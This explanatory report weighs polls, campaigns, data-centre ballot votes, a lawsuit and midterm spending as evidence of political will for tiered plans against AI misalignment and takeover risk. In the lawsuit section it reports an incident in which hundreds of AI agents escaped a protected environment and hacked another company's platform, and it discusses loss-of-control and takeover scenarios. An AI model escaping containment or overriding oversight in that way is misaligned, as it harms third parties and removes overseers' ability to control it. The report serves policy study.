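# Evidence on how much political will for AI safety exists in 2025 and 2026

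## The coordination tiers and what would count as evidence for each

Political will for AI safety is the willingness of people with power to give up something they value, such as time, money or an advantage, to reduce the risk from artificial intelligence. Those people are mainly heads of government, legislators and the executives of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The risk is mostly misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. If a misaligned system is capable enough, people may no longer be able to correct it or switch it off, a situation called loss of control. Takeover risk is the probability that such systems seize control from humans.

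Much of the argument concerns a period that has not fully arrived, in which AI systems do AI research with little human help. Progress could then run faster than anyone can check it. A careful developer would want to slow down, but would lose ground to any rival that kept going. Several writers have therefore drawn up plans with a different version for each coordination tier. The tiers are ranked levels of willingness to slow down that might exist by then, and they differ in who would do so and for how long.

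### Greenblatt's five plans

The letters come from *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), a post by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research. The post ranks five situations by the political will each one requires. The situations also differ in lead time, the months or years an actor can spend on safety before a less careful rival catches up. An AI-generated abstract of the post gives the terms.

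Plan A requires strong international cooperation. It provides about ten years, enough for heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled takeoff (the transition from AI that can automate research to AI far beyond human ability). Plan B has no such agreement, but the US government secures one to three years for focused safety work. Plan C also lacks government support. The leading company is two to nine months ahead and uses that lead to work on misalignment, hurrying towards what the abstract calls a "janky" handoff, the point at which people entrust the remaining work to AI systems.

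Under Plan D, the company as an institution barely cares about safety. A small team inside it uses limited computing power to get what useful research it can from the AIs and prepares a handoff that is at least plausibly safe. Under Plan E, almost nobody does this, and the useful work left is to build political will. Greenblatt's estimate of takeover risk rises from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E.

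### The version of July 2026

The second scheme, *AI 2040*, appeared nine months later, with Greenblatt among its six authors. It is a year-by-year story from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence, AI smarter than humans in every way, until 2040. *AI 2040* recommends this course rather than predicting it. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

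Kokotajlo described five options that a newly elected US president faces where the story branches, in a late July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The table lists them beside the older options.

| Plan | October 2025 version | July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| S | Does not exist | Governments agree to shut frontier AI development down |
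| A | Governments make a strong international agreement; about 10 years | The US and China make a deal that each can verify; about a decade |
| B | The US government secures 1–3 years for safety work | The US government spends its lead on safety and also tries to degrade Chinese AI, perhaps by sabotage |
| C | The leading company spends its own lead of 2–9 months | The US government, or a leading company, accepts a delay of at most a few months while still racing China |
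| D | A small team inside the company works on the danger with little computing power | Companies race at full speed and partner with the government to put AI into the military |
| E | Almost nobody at the company works on the danger | Does not exist |

Plan B has changed the most, from securing time in 2025 to a plan that includes a fight with China in 2026. Plan C used to depend on a company's conscience but can now come from regulation. Kokotajlo describes that regulation as deliberately modest, because a delay of more than a few months would let China win. Plan E is gone, and the 2026 Plan D, which he describes as "do nothing" or "default", is broad enough to cover companies with a small safety team or none.

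Plan S, a shutdown, is a new tier at the other end. In reply to a comment on its announcement, the AI Futures Project called it a serious proposal that might be better than Plan A. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the project does not recommend Plan S because it thinks a shutdown would be unstable and hard to get support for. The line between Plans A and S is blurry. One commenter who had worked on the scenario preferred a variant that restricts the supply of computing power more heavily, and guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years on its own.

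Greenblatt's tiers are situations a safety researcher might face, whereas the 2026 options are choices for a president, a change the table doesn't show. The older scheme therefore depends largely on whether a company will stop, and the newer one on whether Washington will. Both remain in use. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing to *AI 2040*, still thinks of Plan C as something companies do. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) has the companies that take misalignment seriously agree to a mutual pause, which lasts as long as their joint lead over the nearest company that doesn't, perhaps two months or six.

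Alexander also divides the plans into two groups. Plans A and S end the race, while more or less all the others take place within it. This division is crude, but current evidence may often not support a finer one.

Plan C also depends on lead time, which is partly luck. A company whose board would gladly stop for six months can't do so without losing its lead if a rival is two weeks behind, so it would end up in Plan D. The AI Futures Project expects the winner of the race neither to have much of a lead nor to slow down unilaterally. Even strong evidence of sincere concern inside a company is therefore only about half the evidence needed for Plan C.

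### Why present conduct does not settle the tier

A tier describes what people do while AI is automating AI research. Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of that research is the end of 2028, and in his scenario a president makes the choice in 2028 or 2029. Mowshowitz wrote in July 2026 that the world was mostly still on the path of Plan D. He was describing the present, and even if he was right, the world could be on a different path by 2029.

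*Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) draws on Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in crises, and that the future then belongs to whoever has a plausible plan ready. On that view, political will in calm years is a poor guide to what governments would do in a crisis. But a bad enough scare could lead to Plan A, Plan B or a faster race. The same essay reprints a prediction from April 2025 that once AI masters cyberwarfare, governments will come under intense pressure to step in, and that this will hurt the case for a pause because nobody will want to let China's automated hackers get ahead.

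Some evidence is also more durable than the rest. A statute, a staffed agency or a working inspection device will probably still exist in 2029, but the political mood may have changed by then.

### A ladder of evidence

Signs of political will vary a great deal in strength. From weakest to strongest, they run roughly as follows:

- Stated concern: someone tells a pollster, an audience or a committee that AI is dangerous or should slow down. This costs nothing.
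- Salience: how high AI ranks when people name, unprompted, what matters to them. A voter can agree that AI is moving too fast and still vote on rent.
- Public commitment: a government or company announces what it will do, and under what conditions. The price of breaking the promise is embarrassment.
- Binding rule: a law, treaty or contract that somebody else can invoke. It may still demand only what companies do already.
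- Enforcement: an authority has used the rule to inspect, fine or block someone who resisted.
- A cost accepted when it hurts: an actor gives up time, money or advantage that it wanted, with a rival close behind, when it had a way out.

The tiers don't have to be reached in order. For example, a company can hold back a lucrative model without any law requiring it to. It also matters whose will the evidence shows. A fine on a reluctant developer is evidence of the regulator's will but not of any goodwill in the developer.

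An observation, however high on the ladder, helps to pick out a tier only if it is more likely on the way to that tier than on the way to the others. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the evidence equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of those two likelihoods. Someone who starts at 1 to 4 for Plan C against Plan D, and then sees something four times as likely under Plan C, ends at even odds. A poll result equally likely under both plans would leave the odds at 1 to 4.

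This counts especially against the lower rungs. In the scenario Kokotajlo described to 80,000 Hours, AI is the top issue of the 2028 election before the president chooses a course, so high salience precedes both the full-speed race and the deal. He expects large parts of the public to be calling for a shutdown by then. Low salience would tell us more, because Plans A and S would look close to hopeless if hardly anyone cared about AI.

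### Observations that would point to each tier

Public demand for a ban is weak evidence for Plan S because it fits every branch of the story. Much stronger evidence would be a head of government proposing to prohibit the training of frontier models with no date for lifting the ban, or a state cancelling frontier data centres already under construction, which makes little sense for a country that expects to resume soon. A less visible sign would be countries jointly building the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI activities. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) places this step before a global moratorium, but it would also occur on the way to Plan A.

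The strongest evidence for Plan A would be the United States agreeing to inspections. In the scenario's short sketches of Plans B, C and D, talks with China fail because the United States will not let China verify American compliance. Chinese auditors or monitoring devices in American data centres, even as a trial, would therefore be very surprising if the world were headed for any of those three plans.

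Preparation would also be evidence about Plan A. *Introducing Plan A* describes a deal in which the two governments jointly control the supply of new chips, locate at least 98.5% of existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side can audit. The monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. A deal in 2029 therefore needs serious work on the technology by 2027 or 2028, and if nobody has funded that work by then, it would count heavily against Plan A. Cost is a weak excuse, since the initial hardware would take single-digit billions of dollars, according to the summary of Kokotajlo's interview. Chip tracking alone is ambiguous evidence, because a government planning to fight China's AI industry would also want to know where the chips are.

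Domestic limits on research are harder to interpret. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. One item on the wish list is a cap on the share of computing power that companies may devote to research and development, for instance 20%, leaving the rest for serving customers. Such a cap is very unlikely under Plan D because it would take away the computing power companies use to race. But it would at first look the same under Plan A and the regulatory form of Plan C. Offering Beijing the same terms would be evidence for Plan A, while promising to loosen the cap as soon as China closed the gap would be evidence for Plan C.

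Evidence for Plan B would show Washington both holding China back and making American developers use the time gained for safety work, for example by delaying a model for many months while no Chinese competitor is close. Export controls or sabotage of Chinese projects alone would fit an all-out race equally well. A large government safety programme with priority access to the companies' computing power would also point to Plan B. The absence of visible sabotage is weak evidence against Plan B, since a competent saboteur would hide it.

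Plan C is the hardest tier to detect in advance. The company is supposed to go as fast as it can and stop at the last moment, because alignment research is most useful with AIs on the brink of superintelligence. Until then, it behaves like a company that is racing. Alexander's essay attacks the idea that companies should "stop unilaterally, raise awareness" (SURA). In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026) responds that Plan C and an openly nationalist race to build powerful AI first amount in practice to the same thing. That goes too far if the company really does stop, but an outsider would see little difference between the two beforehand.

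An outsider can look for rehearsals of coordination. A leading developer might delay a finished model over a safety finding while a rival was about to ship, and lose customers as a result. Two leading developers might sign a pause agreement with a stated trigger and length. A developer might also publish a plan for how it would use a lead over its rivals. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises such a plan, which two of the scenario's authors drafted for an imaginary responsible company. A published plan is only a commitment, but one that named dates and the share of computing power for safety would be easy to check and embarrassing to drop. A government rule that held up a leading model for weeks or months and survived the company's complaints would also be evidence.

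Plan D is the default, so it is easy to infer too quickly from the lack of anything better, but some signs would directly support it. Companies would loosen their safety commitments at about the time those commitments began to bind. Safety teams would keep publishing alarming results without any effect on release dates. Governments would treat speed as the goal and strike down rules that got in its way. If the safety teams then dissolved, or lost their computing power to product work, that would be Plan E under the older scheme.

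A government takeover of the AI companies has no obvious place on either list. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement complained that the scenario omits one despite strong political motives for it. A takeover would be drastic and costly, but it could serve a slowdown or a faster race equally well, so evidence that politicians want to control AI does not show that they want to slow it.

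## Opinion polls: what people say about AI risk and slowing down

People give up nothing by answering a poll, so opinion polls belong on the bottom two rungs of the ladder. They are still the most plentiful evidence on political will, and the 2026 polls agree that most Americans worry about AI, want rules for it and think it is moving too fast. These are separate findings, though news reports often treat them as one. A person can worry about AI and want safety tests without wanting to halt it, and the tiers differ mainly in the wish to slow down or halt AI.

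Polls that choose respondents at random deserve more trust than polls of opt-in panels, which anyone can join. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent US surveys for the website Our World in Data. All five sample at random, either by dialling random telephone numbers or by recruiting a panel, mostly by post. Roser left out opt-in panels because their results can be badly wrong. One opt-in poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew Research Center asked a random panel the same question, 3% agreed. YouGov, the source of several figures below, uses an opt-in panel, though its results on the pace of AI are close to other pollsters'.

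### Worry about AI

All five surveys found more Americans negative about AI than positive. In June 2026 Pew asked 3,488 adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. It found that 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited, and Democrats (56%) were only slightly more likely than Republicans (49%) to be more concerned. Quinnipiac University telephoned 1,397 adults in March and found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34% expected more good. Quinnipiac's positive share was much higher than Pew's, probably because it didn't offer a middle answer, which 37% chose in Pew's survey.

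People with strong views on AI mostly think it is bad for society. In an October Ipsos survey of 2,545 adults for ABC News and the Washington Post, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

It's less clear that worry is rising. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, jumped to 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Some of the rise since 2021 may come from wording, because Pew first asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave a short definition. In Gallup's survey with Bentley University (2026), the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then returned to 39% in 2026, and young adults' views worsened most. Quinnipiac's harm figure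 had risen by March 2026 but was little changed in September, at 53%.

The models of 2026 can do far more than those of 2023, yet the Pew trend is flat, which is some evidence against the view that fear grows in step with capability. Perhaps opinion jumps after events that people notice. That would fit Friedman's view of crises, but a few short data series are weak evidence for it.

Poll results on whether AI threatens human survival depend heavily on the question. The highest recent figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September after public warnings about rogue AI agents. When asked "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", 38% of respondents were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, which makes the much-quoted 73%. Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe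 the risk exists. That reads slightly too much into it, because people can be concerned about something they think is very unlikely.

Other wordings give much lower numbers. In June 2025, YouGov found 43% concerned about extinction from AI. In March 2026, it found 41% concerned that "a technology", not necessarily AI, would cause the end of the human race. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). So somewhere between a quarter and three quarters of Americans fear extinction from AI, depending on whether pollsters ask if they think it likely or only if they are uneasy about it.

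People also worry more about misuse of AI than about misalignment. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing harm. In a survey early in 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 41% of employed Americans were somewhat or very worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours to AI. A politician could address most of these worries with rules on fraud, weapons and layoffs, without dealing with loss of control.

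### Support for safety rules

Large majorities of Americans support rules for AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 91% called it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 74% called it very important. The day before, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71% prefer candidates who support stricter guardrails. The Annenberg survey of 1,330 adults found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities in both parties.

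"Guardrails" could mean anything from a label on a chatbot to a licence for training a model, and a company developing AI as fast as it can could accept many of the milder versions. On a more specific Quinnipiac question, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. Such standards would constrain companies, at least if failing them blocked a release, but Quinnipiac didn't specify in the question what would happen to a company that failed.

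People who want rules for AI have little faith in the companies that would have to follow them or the government that would write them. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In a January Fox News survey, 63% of registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that when the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked in September which party would handle AI better, 39% trusted neither, 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. A politician who ignores the demand for rules therefore may not lose voters to the other party.

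### Support for slowing down or stopping

To gauge views on AI risk and slowing down, pollsters most often ask whether AI is developing too fast. AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults this question between 24 and 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Earlier that year, Fox News asked about the pace of AI's use, while Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of its development.

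| Pollster and dates (2026) | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure | Democrats / Republicans saying too fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January (registered voters) | about 60% | about 30% | 6% | – | Democrats higher |
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | – |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | – | 77% / 68% |
| AP-NORC (Labow), 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | – | 76% / 54% |

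These figures show no obvious trend, even though the last row comes from weeks when AI was heavily covered in the news. The party gap may be growing, from 9 points in May to 22 in September, though the two figures come from different pollsters. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a poll taken on 18–21 September. If concern about AI is becoming a Democratic position, much of its value by 2029 will depend on who wins the presidency.

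In September, Quinnipiac asked a question closer to policy than whether AI is moving too fast. It gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. 30% chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" and 47% chose to slow down, a total of 77%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

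Even the 30% who chose a stop are not asking for Plan S, because the stop they chose ends once somebody can evaluate safety. A few months of testing might satisfy many of them. None of these questions mentions superintelligence, so they are at best indirect evidence about support for banning it.

The tiers depend most on how far support falls when people have to give something up to slow AI down. Although 91% thought guardrails were important and 86% backed safety standards even if they slowed development, the 5-point gap doesn't measure the effect of mentioning a slowdown, because the questions were different. The bigger problem is that people who already think AI is moving too fast would hardly see slower development as a sacrifice. For most respondents, "even if it slows down AI development" probably made the proposal more attractive.

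On another Quinnipiac question, 81% said safety was more important than staying at the forefront of AI innovation, and 14% said the reverse, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). This counts against the idea that voters would punish any loss of the American lead. But the question didn't mention who would take the lead instead, and the main argument in Washington against a slowdown is that China would.

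AP-NORC asked about China in a list of possible priorities for the government. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about 8 in 10 adults rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, while slightly fewer than half said that about competing with China. This is the best evidence here that the public doesn't share its leaders' priorities. But respondents rated each item separately, so they could call everything important, and none had to say whether they would still want a slowdown if China refused to join.

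None of the polls above measured support for slowing AI at a specific dollar cost, but a Politico poll did this for data centres. According to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37% would support a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if it added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it added $50. The cost here came from building AI infrastructure, so the poll doesn't show how many people would stop supporting a slowdown that hurt their pension fund or employer. It does suggest that the 77% support found without mentioning a cost could shrink a lot.

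### How wording and sponsors move the results

In a YouGov poll of 9–11 May 2026, 71% said AI was moving too fast, 27% said about right and 2% said too slow. These add up to 100%, which leaves no room for people without a view. Three weeks later YouGov (2026) asked a similar question, which makes the two polls close to an experiment. The share saying too fast was lower in every political group, going from 77% to 71% among Democrats, from 68% to 66% among Republicans and from 69% to 59% among Independents.

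The share of Americans saying "too fast" fell between the two polls, most likely because the second poll let people say they weren't sure and many who had been guessing took that option. The share saying "about right" also fell, from 27% to 22%, and almost nobody moved to "too slow". If people had changed their minds, one of those two answers should have grown. Among Independents, 59% said "too fast" and 19% "about right", which leaves about a fifth who gave neither answer.

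This also explains some of the differences in the table. Pew's 63% is lower than YouGov's 71%, but 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure. Among those who gave an opinion, 75% said too fast (63 out of 84), more than YouGov's figure. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told 80,000 Hours that the share choosing "not sure" reaches the high teens or low 20s on some AI questions. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 19% didn't know whether AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Perhaps a fifth of the public has no settled opinion but will pick an answer if a poll requires one.

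Sponsors matter mainly because they choose the questions. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, reported in 2023 that 76% of voters believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and that 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Quinnipiac, which has no stake in the matter, got 73% in 2026 with a "could" question that was similarly easy to agree with. Far fewer people, 27%, told The Argument that extinction was likely.

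In this one comparison, wording affected the result much more than the sponsor did. But an advocacy group can always choose wording that favours its cause and leave disappointing results unpublished. An agree-or-disagree item like the one on global priorities is especially likely to get a favourable result, because some people agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement, and this one didn't mention anything they would have to give up. The same caution should apply to polls that AI companies pay for, since those companies have good reason to mention China, jobs or cures for disease in the question.

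Even neutral pollsters can seem to contradict each other. Politico's poll found more people supporting a local data centre than opposing it, by 37% to 28%, while Annenberg's found 49% opposed and 21% in favour. When views are this unsettled, a single poll is weak evidence, and a result deserves confidence only when several differently worded questions produce it. That is true of the finding that most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but not of the finding that most fear extinction.

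### How much people care

Far more Americans say they are concerned about AI than name it as a top national problem. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, and in the figures available by mid-2026 only about 1% named AI. Polls that use a fixed list can miss an issue completely. Pew's February 2025 ranking of 24 national problems, for example, didn't include AI.

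In the poll that Jain reports, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6% placed AI among their two most important issues. About 2% did both, since 25% thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI that highly. Most of the 6% therefore don't think extinction likely, so they presumably rank AI highly for other reasons, such as its effect on work or electricity bills.

People who say humanity will probably die out may still rank another issue higher because they don't quite believe it, and say "likely" as an easy way to express dislike of AI or of the companies that make it. They may also think extinction is a century away. Or they may sincerely believe it but see no way to vote on it, which would fit the 39% who trust neither party on AI. In that case, their concern could turn into votes quite suddenly once a serious candidate took up the issue, whereas insincere belief would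 probably continue to have little political effect.

People's behaviour gives some support to the first explanation. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that roughly one in four adults use AI chatbots every day, even though more adults expect AI to harm society than to benefit it. Someone can use a chatbot at work and still want a treaty, but this level of use shows that most of the worry has not yet required people to give up much. The salience figures predate the September warnings and the last months of the midterm campaign, so they may already be too low.

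### Other countries

Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. In 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). People were more fearful for the future in wealthy countries where many people use AI daily, a pattern Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

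Ipsos found a similar regional pattern in its 32-country *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, with people in Asia and Latin America more excited and people in Europe and North America more nervous. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, 35% of Americans say AI is having a negative effect on society today and 10% say a positive one, while most call the effect mixed.

These questions are about feelings, and a hopeful public may still want strict safety rules. But a public that expects AI to make it richer seems less likely to press for a ten-year delay. China matters most for Plan A, and there is little sound public data on what people there think about loss of control or a slowdown. Chinese public opinion might matter less, though, because the government doesn't face competitive elections.

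### What follows for each tier

Only 2% to 8% of Americans say that AI is developing too slowly. If most said so, Plans A and S would need a president to act against the public as well as the industry. The large majorities in these polls therefore remove one obstacle to a slowdown. They make a slowdown only slightly more likely, though, because the same majorities existed throughout 2026 while the companies raced.

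**Plan S.** The 30% who would stop development until its safety can be evaluated are a sizeable base for a shutdown movement. But because they would stop it only until then, a politician who offers a short pause with tests could win their support just as easily. About 2% of voters both expect extinction and treat AI as a top issue, far too few to force a shutdown on a reluctant government.

**Plan A.** Voters seem willing to accept slower AI development and to risk some of the American lead. The questions above don't mention a ten-year delay or Chinese inspectors in American data centres, and support for either could be much lower than 77%. The strongest evidence here against political will for Plan A is the low priority voters give AI, though it would count heavily only if it lasted into 2028.

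The public likes the safety work in Plan B but gives less weight to the plan's other half, competing with China, which fewer than half of adults consider very important. Polls are almost useless for predicting covert sabotage because it needs no public support in advance.

The regulatory form of **Plan C** is almost exactly a policy that 86% support: independent standards that can delay a model. The delay is short and voters would give up little, so this support is the least likely to collapse once voters feel the effects. Polls are little help in predicting whether a company would use its own lead for safety, which depends on its board and how close its rivals are.

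**Plan D.** We would expect widespread worry with low salience if companies were going to race to the end, because politicians can safely agree with the public and then do nothing. We would also expect it a few years before a crisis changed the government's course. It would therefore be hard to defend a likelihood ratio much different from 1 between Plan D and Plan C based on polls alone.

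## Campaigns and elections: the backlash against AI on the left and the right

Campaigns are better evidence of political will than polls because they require people to give money, time or votes. American opponents of AI gave all three in 2026. They won nearly every local vote on data centres, and in the midterm elections of 3 November the Democrats, many of whom had campaigned against the technology industry, won both houses of Congress. But most of this backlash has little to do with takeover risk, and the people in it agree much more on what they oppose than on what they want.

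### Who belongs to the backlash

*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) divides American AI politics into six groups, three of which supply most of the opposition to the industry. The AI populists, on the left, object to who controls AI rather than to the technology itself. The MAGA populists, on the Trump-supporting right, distrust Big Tech and have turned against data centres. The AI safety faction thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic and wants binding rules for frontier developers. It is the only one of the three whose opposition starts from a concern like loss of control.

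The backlash on the left is mostly about jobs and money. The progressives around Senator Bernie Sanders have settled on moratoria and on protecting workers, usually through the tax system, according to *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026). Teachers' unions help fund Guardrails Alliance, a committee that campaigns against candidates backed by the AI industry. Black environmental organisers had been fighting data centres over pollution and utility bills for years before the issue reached national politics (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*).

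Concern for children and religion play a larger part in the backlash on the right. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, on harm from AI companion chatbots. They planned a training course for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls creating superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous, though he wants AI tools that cure diseases. According to Transformer, a news site on AI policy, safety advocates also hoped in December 2025 that the Pope would rally support for regulation.

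The left and the right share some complaints about AI. *As the US Midterms Approach* (Schneier) describes much of the 2025 debate as a contest between humans and machines, in which each model that writes or teaches better threatens writers and teachers. In the 2026 campaign, groups on both sides attacked their opponents over data centres, according to *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

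### The superintelligence statement

The most famous joint action, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, came a year before the midterms. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it.

An open letter calling for a ban on AI superintelligence launched on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists a very mixed group of first signers, including the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, two evangelical leaders and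 an adviser to the Pope. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton also signed. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signers the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The letter had over 50,000 signatures at the time and 71,390 by July 2026.

The text can be read in two ways, which is probably why Bannon and Rice could both sign it. A prohibition with no end date resembles Plan S, but one of the signers, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Plans S, A and C differ on points the text leaves open, including who would judge the scientific consensus, how the prohibition would be enforced, and whether the United States should stop if China doesn't.

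Signing also carried little risk. Bannon and Beck may have risked something, since they support a president who wants AI developed fast, but most of the others had nothing to lose. The statement is therefore evidence only of stated concern, the lowest level of political will. It mainly shows that concern about superintelligence had not yet become a party position in late 2025. A second left-right coalition published shared "pro-human" principles for AI in March 2026, which suggests that the alliance lasted at least into the election year.

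### Data centres

Opponents of data centres have won local votes that affect companies. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 measures, and 40 went against the industry. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counts 21 of the measures in Ohio, where four towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts and five banned all data centres. Another seven measures were in Illinois. A Wisconsin measure requires voters' approval for any development that costs more than $450 million.

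The 40-to-1 result somewhat overstates the legal effect of the votes. Some of the Illinois measures and the one in New Jersey were only advisory, and a small town can only keep a data centre out of that town. Still, residents of Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*).

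Texas matters more than all the towns together. On 21 September its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, told the state's environmental regulator to halt data centre permits. He still lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who blamed him for the speed of the build-out and promised a moratorium. Afterwards, Goldman Sachs warned investors to expect short-term moratoria that could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. That figure could include anything from cancelled sites to delays of a few months. Technology shares fell on fears of a slower build-out, so investors seem to have taken the threat seriously.

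This looks like evidence from near the top of the ladder, because states and towns are giving up investment. But the reasons given don't concern how AI systems behave. Trapnell lists voters' worries as water, electricity, land and noise, and Hinojosa's moratorium would last until Texas passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. A developer that brought its own power station and recycled its water could meet every condition without any limit on the AI systems it trained.

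If a state cancelled frontier data centres already under construction, that would be strong evidence for Plan S. Texas has sites that could qualify, including Nexus Hubbard, a 6,400-megawatt site meant mostly to serve Anthropic. But a temporary stop that ends with a water law is what we would expect if the state intended to let construction resume.

### The lawsuit to halt frontier development

On 12 November, four nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco Superior Court that centres on loss of control over AI. The consumer group Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models.

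The plaintiffs rely on California's unfair competition law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they call five practices unlawful, including the development of superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems. The groups say the dangers of AI have harmed them by forcing them to divert resources from other work.

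Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with an incident from July, when hundreds of AI agents escaped from a supposedly protected environment at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI found out days later. The plaintiffs use the executives' own warnings as evidence against them, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". They also cite Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, which warns investors that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

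No court had ruled by mid-November. An order to stop would go far beyond a Plan C delay, but it would leave Chinese developers free to continue. It seems unlikely that a state judge would halt an industry of this size under a general business statute. The suit is better evidence of political will among campaigners than among people with power. It may also make it harder for outsiders to judge what the companies believe, because if frank statements about risk become exhibits in court, company lawyers will advise executives to make fewer of them.

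### Money in the midterms

Most of the campaign money came through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on an election as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates. The two dominant networks were Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws, and Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. Leading the Future's largest donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Two newer committees, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, belong to the AI populists and specialise in attacking candidates they consider too close to the industry.

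The industry's committees spent less than their opponents. Gage puts total spending at $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from the industry side and $44.4 million from the safety and populist side. Another tracker, run by the writer Molly White, puts the total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

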